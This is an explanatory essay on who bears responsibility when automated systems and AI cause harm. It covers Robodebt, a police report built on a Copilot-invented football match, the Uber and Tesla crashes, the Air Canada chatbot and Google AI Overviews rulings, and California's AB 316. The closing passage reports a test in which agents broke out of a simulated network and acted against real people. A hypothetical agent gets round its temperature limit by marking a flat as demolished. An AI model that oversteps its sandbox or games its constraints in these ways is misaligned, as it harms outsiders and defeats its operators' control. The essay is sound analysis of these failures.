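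The anti-corruption commission took longer because it first decided, in June 2024, not to investigate the six people referred to it. According to Curtis, in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*, its reasons were that the royal commission had already explored their conduct fully and that the anti-corruption commission couldn't impose sanctions itself. But its commissioner knew one of the six and hadn't kept far enough away from the matter, a problem Robertson (2025) examines in *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*. The decision didn't stand, and an investigation began in 2025.

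The investigation ended in March 2026, after investigators took evidence from more than 40 witnesses. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Monthly update March 2026* (2026) reports that two of the six people investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. A statement by the independent MP Kate Chaney, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), names the two. Mark Withnell, a former general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials preparing the 2015 cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other four included Morrison, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

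Both findings of corruption concern deceiving colleagues or a watchdog. Someone can approve an unlawful scheme through carelessness without being corrupt, so the finding about the other four doesn't mean they took reasonable care. It also doesn't overturn Holmes's criticisms of Morrison, because she asked whether he had done his job as a minister.

### The match that never took place

West Midlands Police, the force for Birmingham in England, had many people who could have checked its work. Aston Villa was due to host the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The force advised a safety advisory group, a panel of officials and others convened by the city council, that no away fans should attend. The group agreed on 16 October, but after a public outcry it arranged to reconsider on 24 October. Its chair asked the police for a written report that would be "robust and capable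 of carrying the weight which may be placed on it".

The report said that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, listed seven other inaccuracies in the document in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). Most concerned a match between Maccabi and Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024. For example, the police report said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police told Cooke that one Maccabi supporter had been thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

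It is unclear how many of the errors came from AI. Cooke's letter links only the West Ham match to it. The Home Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, reported in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that it had seen confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also began as a query to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The MPs believe some of this material was in a letter a senior officer sent to the panel's chair on 10 October, six days before the ban.

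People could have made other errors in the police report without AI. The report put the number of Dutch officers deployed at 5,000. Dutch commanders told Cooke they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. Craig Guildford, the force's chief constable, told MPs that the number was a commander's "professional assumption" about how many officers the Dutch would have needed over several days.

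The ban might well have gone ahead without these mistakes. The force had high-confidence intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves, and both Cooke and the MPs accepted that the match was high-risk. Guildford told MPs that the West Ham error had "no material impact" on the document. He may have been right about its effect on the ban, since the panel made its first decision before the report arrived. But as with the surveyor's unread draft, the duty to check didn't depend on whether the mistake changed anything.

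### How the explanation changed

Guildford gave MPs three accounts of where the match had come from:

| Date | Guildford's account |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | "Social media scraping"; when an MP suggested an AI search, he answered "not at all" |
| 6 January 2026 | "We do not use AI"; one person had done one Google search |
| 12 January 2026 | The match came from Microsoft Copilot |

The first account is in the transcript of the Home Affairs Committee's December hearing. At the January hearing, recorded in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the chair asked whether the officer had used Google's AI function. Guildford replied that he had been told it was just a Google search. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara also denied that the force had used AI.

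They were both wrong, and people in the force already knew it. The MPs understood that staff had disclosed the use of Copilot within the force by 6 January, but that nobody had told Guildford before he gave evidence. One person had described the false match to Cooke's inspectors as "an AI hallucination". In his letter of 12 January, Guildford apologised and said he had believed what he told the committee. Steerpike quotes him as writing that he "had understood and been advised" that the match came from a Google search.

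The MPs accepted that the chief constable hadn't intended to mislead them, but criticised him for "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". An MP had asked him specifically about AI on 1 December, so he had five weeks to find out who had done the search and ask what they had used. He was also answering for thousands of people when he said "We do not use AI", and the use of Copilot had been unauthorised, so he could know what the force permitted without knowing what its staff did.

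The use of Copilot explains where the false match came from, but not why it was still in a report for the panel weeks later. Neither of the earlier accounts would have explained that either, because a claim from social media or a Google search needs checking just as much. O'Hara told MPs that the match had come up at one of the first planning meetings, when the force still expected to host the away fans. He fairly presented this as evidence that nobody had searched for material to justify a ban, but it also means that experienced officers didn't catch the error during several weeks of planning.

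The claim should have been easy to check. According to Guildford's January account, the officer turned to the internet only after finding nothing in the national football intelligence system. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, confirmed that the system held no information about Maccabi playing in Britain. (The club had played Chelsea and Stoke City some years earlier, apparently without recorded trouble.) That gap should have raised doubts about a claim concerning a match in London less than two years before. When an MP asked why the force hadn't talked to London's police about it, Guildford answered that he believed it was because the information was irrelevant, in which case the force could have left it out.

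Cooke thought that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, had influenced the force's assessment. He didn't find that antisemitism or political interference had influenced any individual officer. Most of the errors he listed made Maccabi's fans look more dangerous, or the disorder in Amsterdam look worse, than the evidence supported. Confirmation bias makes an AI assistant's mistakes harder to catch, because people are less likely to check an answer they expected. It also explains the force's failure better than the AI does, because it accounts for the errors that came from the AI as well as those that didn't.

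### Who had to answer for it

On 14 January, the day Cooke's letter came out, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she had no confidence in Guildford. Black Country Radio's *Home secretary Shabana Mahmood says she has no confidence in police chief* reports that she couldn't dismiss him, because that power belonged to the area's elected police and crime commissioner. Guildford stepped down later that month. *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job* (Wood, 2026) reports that he left with almost £60,000.

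The invented match was only one of the reasons he lost the job. Cooke also criticised the force for consulting the local Jewish community too late, exaggerating the fans' part in the violence, and keeping poor records. An officer had thrown away his handwritten notes of a crucial conversation with the Dutch police after writing them up in an email.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious allegations against the police, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It sees an indication of possible gross misconduct by Guildford, by a senior officer who led the work on the report, and by the staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC alleges that Guildford may have failed to ensure that such an influential document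 was properly scrutinised. It is investigating the other two officers for possible misconduct, and has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

The staff member is the most likely to become a moral crumple zone, because they were closest to the tool and probably had the least authority. If the allegation is true, they should have warned colleagues where the information came from. But the senior officers who prepared and approved the report also had a duty to check it, and they could have asked for a source without knowing about Copilot. The IOPC's decision to investigate people at several levels makes it less likely that the staff member alone will be blamed.

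The police could also deflect responsibility onto the safety panel. Guildford pointed out at the first hearing that the panel had made the decision, and Simon Foster, the police and crime commissioner, wrote to MPs that "accountability and liability" lay with it. The ban was formally the panel's decision, but the panel relied on the police for its facts, and Cooke thought the force had argued so strongly that members had little choice but to agree. The MPs also criticised the panel for accepting the recommendation on very little evidence. If the panel defers to the police as experts, and the police say the decision is the panel's, nobody has to defend the evidence.

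### Removing checks and skipping them

Robodebt's designers removed human checks, whereas the police force in Birmingham had checks but didn't use them. Cooke found that some of the material in the 24 October report had never passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and that the commander in charge of intelligence for the match wasn't involved in preparing the report.

One sceptical reader in Birmingham could have removed the West Ham match, but a sceptical clerk at Centrelink could have helped only the person whose file they opened, while the system kept making the same kind of error in other cases. Having an official approve every letter again wouldn't have solved this if the official had used the same average. The people best placed to stop Robodebt were those who could change the rule or insist on an answer to the lawyers' doubts, so more of the responsibility lies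 with senior officials and ministers. Australia's later rules on accountable officials for government AI, discussed below, are aimed at that level.

Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) describes the British inspectorate's final report, published in September, which recommends that chief constables introduce robust quality checks for AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments. The report also recommends new guidance telling safety panel members to declare any use of AI tools and always have a human verify the results. West Midlands Police has barred the use of AI for similar intelligence work.

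A declaration would help a panel decide what to examine first, but it depends on people admitting what they used. In this case the use of Copilot was unauthorised, and those who knew didn't tell the chief constable in time. A ban could make staff less willing to admit it. Requiring a source for every factual claim would avoid this problem. The author would have had to produce a fixture list or a match report for the West Ham game, whether the claim came from Copilot, Google or a colleague's memory.

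## Drivers and car makers: Uber in Tempe and Tesla in Florida

In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and the only person convicted was the employee behind the wheel. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the case to illustrate the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb blame and so protect the technology.

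A moral crumple zone shifts blame from the machine and the organisation behind it to the human, which is the opposite of what a lawyer does by saying the AI invented a case.

Elish thinks this is more than scapegoating, because a system's design can shift blame onto the operator without anyone planning it. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors on an Air France flight over the Atlantic. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, who stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes. But under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's.

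Elish expects crumple zones to form when an accident gets immediate publicity and a human was visibly at the controls, and both were true in Tempe. No crumple zone formed around the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators couldn't see that anything was wrong, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press took notice.

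### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 Elaine Herzberg, whom KPBS (2019) names as the victim, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's test car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself towards her at about 44 mph with one operator on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed what happened in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

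| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The label changes to "other", an unknown object that isn't moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
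| 1.2 | The label returns to "bicycle". Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second pause in braking begins |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking steadily into the car's lane. It detected her 4.4 seconds before it calculated that a collision was imminent.

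Uber had programmed the pause because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber also meant the pause to give the operator time to take over, but the car didn't warn her when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. By then hard braking couldn't prevent it, so the software didn't brake hard, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

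The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies expected the two systems' radars to interfere, and the brakes had no way of prioritising conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's path and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a broadly similar result with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

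### What Uber left to the operator

With the other protections weakened or switched off, Uber relied mainly on the operator in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but its records show she hadn't. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

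The operator was plainly careless. Arizona bans drivers from watching video, Uber banned operators from using phones, and she had completed three weeks of training. But Uber had good reason to expect this kind of carelessness. People are bad at watching for rare failures in an automated system, and the NTSB cites research showing that they get worse as the system gets more reliable. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, even though managers rarely checked the cameras that filmed them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed this operator's recordings. Uber had nevertheless rewarded her performance in late 2017.

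Until that autumn, each car had carried two people. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, partly so that it could run more cars, and provided a tablet to make the notes easier. The second person had also helped watch the road, and their presence had reminded the first to pay attention.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no dedicated safety manager. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed were Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

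### At fault and a crumple zone

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. That November, according to Insurance Journal's *New NTSB Report in Fatal Crash in Arizona Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (2019), prosecutors still hadn't decided whether to charge the operator. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

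It is easier to prosecute one person for watching television than a company for failures in its software, staffing and supervision. This difficulty, known as the problem of many hands, helps explain the different outcomes, but it does not show that Uber was less at fault.

If the operator had been telling the truth about the tablet, and had looked down to record an unusual event as Uber had asked her to, the car would have behaved the same way and Herzberg might still have died. Uber's failures would have been just as serious, but it would have been much harder to call the operator careless.

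So a person can be both at fault and a moral crumple zone. The operator was at fault because she could have watched the road and didn't. She was also a crumple zone to the extent that people treated her fault as the explanation for the whole crash and stopped asking why the car hadn't braked. Elish quotes Tempe's police chief saying soon after the crash that Uber "would likely not be at fault". The NTSB avoided this mistake, since most of its findings concern the company. But American law bars its reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so a jury would have had to learn about Uber's failures from other evidence.

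### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The driver in the Florida case had more control over his car. Tesla's Autopilot can steer and manage a car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using it in a Model S near Key Largo when he dropped his phone. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he drove through an intersection at about 62 mph while bending down to look for the phone. His car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. She died, and he was badly injured.

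McGee admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had been paying attention. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. Tesla (2025) relied heavily on both facts in its motion to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car could have prevented it.

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo argued that Autopilot was defective in three ways. McGee could use it on a road where it shouldn't have been available. It monitored his attention through his hands on the wheel, although a camera could have tracked where he was looking. Its automatic emergency braking responded only to obstacles in the car's own lane. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately.

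Tesla's marketing mattered because, under one of Florida's tests, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a reasonably foreseeable way. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". That phrase plainly describes a moral crumple zone. The footage later turned out to have been staged. Tesla did also tell drivers to stay alert. Elish quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, saying in 2015 that drivers couldn't yet "abdicate responsibility" and had to keep their hands on the wheel.

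In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) argues that the result should warn the company that juries may not accept its strategy of blaming the driver. McGee would have been a moral crumple zone if his admission had ended the case, but the jury also held Tesla liable for its share of the fault.

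The jury may not have based its verdict only on Autopilot's design. Tesla complains that jurors also heard about other crashes and about its handling of data from McGee's car, although the judge had found no bad faith in that handling.

### From 33% to $243 million

Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the verdict at $329 million. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, made up $200 million, and the other $129 million was compensation for the victims' losses. McGee's 67% share of the compensation was $86.43 million, which Tesla doesn't have to pay, and Tesla's 33% was $42.57 million. The jury imposed the punitive damages on Tesla alone, so the court didn't reduce them for McGee's fault. Tesla's share of the compensation and the punitive damages total $242.57 million, which matches the figure in CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*.

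Tesla argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation a defendant actually owes, and that the US Constitution limits them here to no more than that compensation. Its main argument is that it should pay no punitive damages at all, because Florida reserves them for a reckless disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. The amounts would be:

| Punitive damages | Tesla's share of compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
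|---|---|---|---|
| As the jury decided | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| None | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |

The cap matters only if the court subtracts McGee's share before calculating it. Three times the full $129 million would be $387 million, well above the award. Florida may have good reasons for wanting predictable limits, but on Tesla's reading, a more careless driver would lower the maximum punishment for the manufacturer's conduct. If the jury had put 90% of the fault on McGee, the cap would have fallen to $38.7 million, even if Tesla had done the same things.

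Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, Fortune (2025) reports. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, and the dispute has since moved to a federal appeals court. According to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July asking the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply the three-to-one cap. They argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March.

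### Does blaming drivers make manufacturers less careful?

Tempe provides the best evidence that it can. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to deal with jaywalkers, while its software made no allowance for them. It also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking and then removed the second operator, leaving one person to catch whatever the software missed. Uber was therefore relying on the operator to prevent crashes, but the NTSB's report doesn't show that its managers were also counting on the operator to take the blame for them.

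Tesla had a financial reason to blame drivers. Fortune reports that many similar lawsuits before this one were dismissed or settled. Even in a case it lost, a manufacturer that expected to pay 33% of the compensation would pay $42.57 million of a $129 million loss, so it would save only that much by preventing the loss. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash elsewhere in Florida, the NTSB asked six manufacturers, including Tesla, to find better ways to tell whether drivers were paying attention. Two years later, McGee's car still judged this by checking for hands on the wheel.

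Tesla replies that it met or exceeded industry standards, and that the plaintiffs' experts couldn't name a 2019 car with every feature they wanted. But the court in *The T.J. Hooper* held that industry practice doesn't settle what is reasonable. Some of those features were also already on sale. Cadillac's Super Cruise, available since 2017, monitored drivers with a camera and worked only on mapped highways.

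Tesla's stronger argument is that these features might not have prevented the crash. A camera might not have stopped McGee from reaching for his phone, and without Autopilot he could still have sped through the intersection. But he might not have taken his eyes off the road if he had been steering the car himself.

Manufacturers sometimes do more than the law requires. Elish notes that Google's self-driving programme gave up on designs that needed a human to take over in difficult situations, because it didn't think it could reasonably solve the handover problem. Uber had made its main fixes by December 2018, before prosecutors had decided whether to charge it. It changed its radars' frequency so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, put a second person back in each car and removed the pause in braking. Arizona had already suspended Uber's testing, so the company had reasons to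 improve that didn't depend on a court.

Punitive damages change the incentive too. The $242.57 million is almost twice the full $129 million loss. Under Tesla's three-to-one cap, a manufacturer would pay at most four times its share of the compensation, including punitive damages. That total could exceed the full loss only if the jury put more than 25% of the fault on the manufacturer. This could be a strong incentive, but only if manufacturers expect juries to award punitive damages fairly often.

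### Does suing manufacturers make drivers careless?

Tesla told the court that manufacturers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". It conceded that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers, but argued that such features protect many more people and that large verdicts would lead companies to abandon them. This warning is mainly about how manufacturers will behave. A related worry is that drivers will take less care if someone else pays for their crashes.

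Some crashes show why it would be unfair to make the manufacturer pay for everything. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a driver in Texas who pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, and drove into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. If the driver alone controlled the car, a lawsuit against the manufacturer would reduce what the driver had to pay, even though the driver was the person who most needed to be careful. But the crash doesn't show that people drive this way because they expect the manufacturer to pay.

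The verdict came six years after McGee dropped his phone, so it can't have influenced him. The jury also assigned him most of the fault. Few private drivers could pay anything close to $86.43 million, so moving part of a sum that large to Tesla would barely change what they stood to lose. Drivers can also be prosecuted or killed, and a company's liability doesn't protect them from either.

Familiarity with a system that usually works is a more likely cause of carelessness. The operator in Tempe had completed her route 73 times with the software driving. Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla faces a growing number of lawsuits over its driver assistance. If the lawsuits lead Tesla to monitor drivers more closely, liability could make drivers more careful. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera system that alerts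 operators when they look away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to their supervisor. Tesla's customers have no supervisor, but the alert would work just as well in their cars, no matter who had to pay for a crash.

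## The claim that the AI acted on its own

When an AI system deals with the public directly, the company has no driver or signing lawyer to blame, so it may blame the system. The autonomy defence is the argument that a defendant is not liable because the AI caused the harm on its own. The most often cited example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim over the price of two flights before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

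### A chatbot's advice on bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, which barred claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied for the discount before flying home, but the airline refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

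Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it couldn't be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and wrote that it in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That last phrase was Rivers's description of what the argument implied, although a BBC account quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) attributes it to the airline.

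The argument Air Canada actually made was broader than the autonomy defence and even less likely to succeed. If the airline weren't liable for what its chatbot told customers, the same would be true of its call-centre staff. But employers are normally liable for what their staff tell customers at work, so treating the chatbot as a separate agent wouldn't have helped either.

Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. That didn't by itself make the airline liable, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Rivers also had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make sure that its statements were accurate and not misleading, and he found that it hadn't. The airline had given him no information about the nature of its chatbot, and it couldn't explain why customers should have to check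 one part of its website against another.

He didn't set out what would have been enough, so the case is little help to a company that wants to know how much testing a chatbot needs. An airline that could show careful testing and quick corrections might have had a real defence. Air Canada had to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars, of which $650.88 was damages. (Two $10 slips in the tribunal's arithmetic left Moffatt $20 short.)

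### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

Google had a more developed argument when two related Munich publishers took it to court over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results. The regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled on 28 May. The case concerned searches for the name of the publishers' online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's own autocomplete suggested.

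In January 2026 such a search produced an overview that began with "yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. It described subscription traps and unanswered letters, and advised readers what to do. A second version also mentioned bills for services supposedly agreed in phone calls that had never happened. Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source it listed, a law firm's warning about one of those companies, didn't mention the publishers.

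Google argued that it only ran a search engine that automatically displayed other people's information, so it was liable only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation. Germany's highest civil court had accepted this argument for ordinary search results, because nobody can check the whole web in advance. At the hearing, Google added that users could see the links and knew not to trust AI answers blindly.

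PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) summarises the court's main reasons. The overviews were in Google's own words, they contained claims that weren't in any source, and treating them as search results would have left the publishers without a remedy, since they couldn't sue the linked websites over statements those sites had never made. The court also pointed out that only Google could influence the system's algorithms, and that Google could check an overview against its source pages without contacting the people who wrote them.

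The court held that a false statement doesn't become acceptable just because a reader could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, since many people read no further. The overviews were complete in themselves and included no sign that they might be unreliable. The court added that if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

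The lawyers who signed AI-drafted briefs had a duty to check them because clients and judges relied on their signatures. A person who searches for a publisher has made no such promise, and the publisher suffers if that person believes a false answer. Even if readers ought to be more sceptical, their carelessness wouldn't excuse Google for being careless about the publishers.

German law allows an injunction of this kind without fault, so the court didn't have to set a standard of care. It did consider whether Google should have to check an overview only after a complaint. That rule wouldn't have helped Google, because the publishers had complained on 2 February by letter, email and online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and the court found that Google hadn't compared the overview's statements with their sources even after the complaints.

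The AI's involvement also weakened one of Google's defences. German law strongly protects opinions, and some of the statements counted as opinions. Although the court held Google responsible for these statements as its own, it gave their protection as opinions less weight because an algorithm had produced them and they didn't express anybody's conviction.

The court issued an interim injunction granting most of what the publishers had asked for, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It refused to ban a claim that they worked with a debt collector, because they hadn't shown that it was false. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google responded that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information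 already on the web. That is a poor answer here, since none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the companies in question.

### California's AB 316, clause by clause

A California statute addresses the defence that an AI acted on its own. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added it to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, which has been in force since January 2026.

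Subdivision (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that varies in its autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) takes this to cover everything from search engines to the most advanced models. Software that only applied fixed rules, like Robodebt's, might fall outside the definition, but nobody could plausibly claim that it acted on its own anyway.

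In a lawsuit over harm allegedly caused by AI, subdivision (b) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm". The ban applies to the company that trained a model, a firm that adapted it, and a business that used it.

Subdivision (c) preserves other arguments. Its first paragraph keeps "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", so a defendant can still argue that the AI's output didn't cause the injury, or that no reasonable person could have foreseen it. The wording is slightly odd, because a defendant has to prove an affirmative defence, whereas in a negligence case the injured person must normally prove causation and foreseeability.

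The second paragraph still allows evidence about the comparative fault "of any other person or entity". A business that used an AI system and the system's developer can therefore still blame each other. A defendant might call the AI itself an "entity" and ask the jury to assign it a share of the fault, but allowing this would defeat subdivision (b). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that AI systems "are not responsible actors", only tools that people use, and a court would probably agree. The experiment with mock jurors suggests that judges may need to explain this to juries.

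### The case for the bill and against it

The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's two sponsors, argued that people who profit from AI shouldn't be able to blame its autonomy when it harms someone. It also thought that victims shouldn't have to wait for the courts to settle this, since courts had taken 25 years to apply ordinary product liability law to Amazon's marketplace. The Senate Judiciary Committee reasoned that the risk of being sued gives companies a reason to test and monitor their products, and that immunity takes that reason away. The incentive model described earlier implies the same for a user whose checking matters.

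TechNet, a technology industry group, warned that the bill could create strict liability by barring arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that the bill restricted what defendants could argue before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue.

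The worry about evidence was reasonable, because the bill had no subdivision (c) at the time. The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) dates the amendment that added it to 2 September 2025, and LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the bill then passed its last Assembly vote by 78 to 0. The objection about strict liability was always weaker, because an injured person who sues for negligence still has to prove that the defendant was careless.

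A better criticism is that the statute may not change much. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the autonomy defence "theoretical". It had found no sign of anyone using it in California and doubted that it would work. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the final analysis before the vote, confirms that courts hadn't tested the defence. Companies sued over AI had relied on other arguments, such as free speech and the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for users' posts. Yet the Senate warned in its cost estimate that plaintiffs might win more often. That could happen only if some judges would otherwise have accepted the defence.

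### A flooded flat

If a judge accepts the claim that the AI acted on its own, it will most likely be under the law on intervening causes. Under this law, an independent event can break the chain of causation between someone's carelessness and the harm, so the careless person isn't liable.

Suppose a property company near Lake Tahoe lets an AI agent run the heating in its flats and tells it to cut costs, but sets no minimum temperature. One night in January the agent turns off the heating in an empty flat, the pipes burst, and the flood does $20,000 of damage to the flat below. The owner of that flat sues the company for negligence.

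Without section 1714.46, the company could admit that it should have set a minimum but argue that the agent's decision was an independent cause. If the judge agreed, the neighbour would get nothing. The statute bars that argument, so she recovers her $20,000 if she proves that setting no minimum was careless and that a flood was a foreseeable result, which shouldn't be hard to prove in the mountains in winter.

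Suppose the company had set and tested a minimum temperature that the agent couldn't override, but a hidden fault in a new thermostat made the cold flat look warm. The company took reasonable care, so the claim against it fails with or without the statute. The neighbour may still have a claim against the thermostat's manufacturer. The statute wouldn't have changed the result in *Moffatt* either, because Rivers rejected the airline's argument without one.

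The difficult cases are those in which an agent does something strange. Suppose it got round the minimum by marking the flat as demolished, a trick nobody had considered. The company is not entitled to argue that the agent did this on its own, but it can argue that the trick was unforeseeable and that its tests had given no sign of it. Both arguments describe the same event, but the second requires the company to say what it tested, which is what the neighbour most needs to know.

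The California Legislature's final analysis is unclear about how far the bill goes. It describes the claim that an AI "acted unforeseeably" as one the bill seeks to rule out, but it also explains that defendants can still present evidence about foreseeability. The text of the statute supports allowing that evidence. If courts allow it, the statute won't close the responsibility gap, because a victim may still have to bear the loss when an AI agent does something no reasonable company could have anticipated.

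Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* advises businesses that use AI to investigate their vendors, document how they deploy each system, and allocate responsibility clearly in contracts. Investigating vendors could prevent harm, and the records would help show whether a business had been careful. The contracts only settle which company pays, and someone like the neighbour is not a party to them.

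### The agents that attacked real people

Foreseeability is harder to judge when an agent can plan and improvise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to consider it after an incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, for example by finding a protected piece of data. Staff ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

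AISI counted 19 such actions, most of them part of one sustained effort by one agent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

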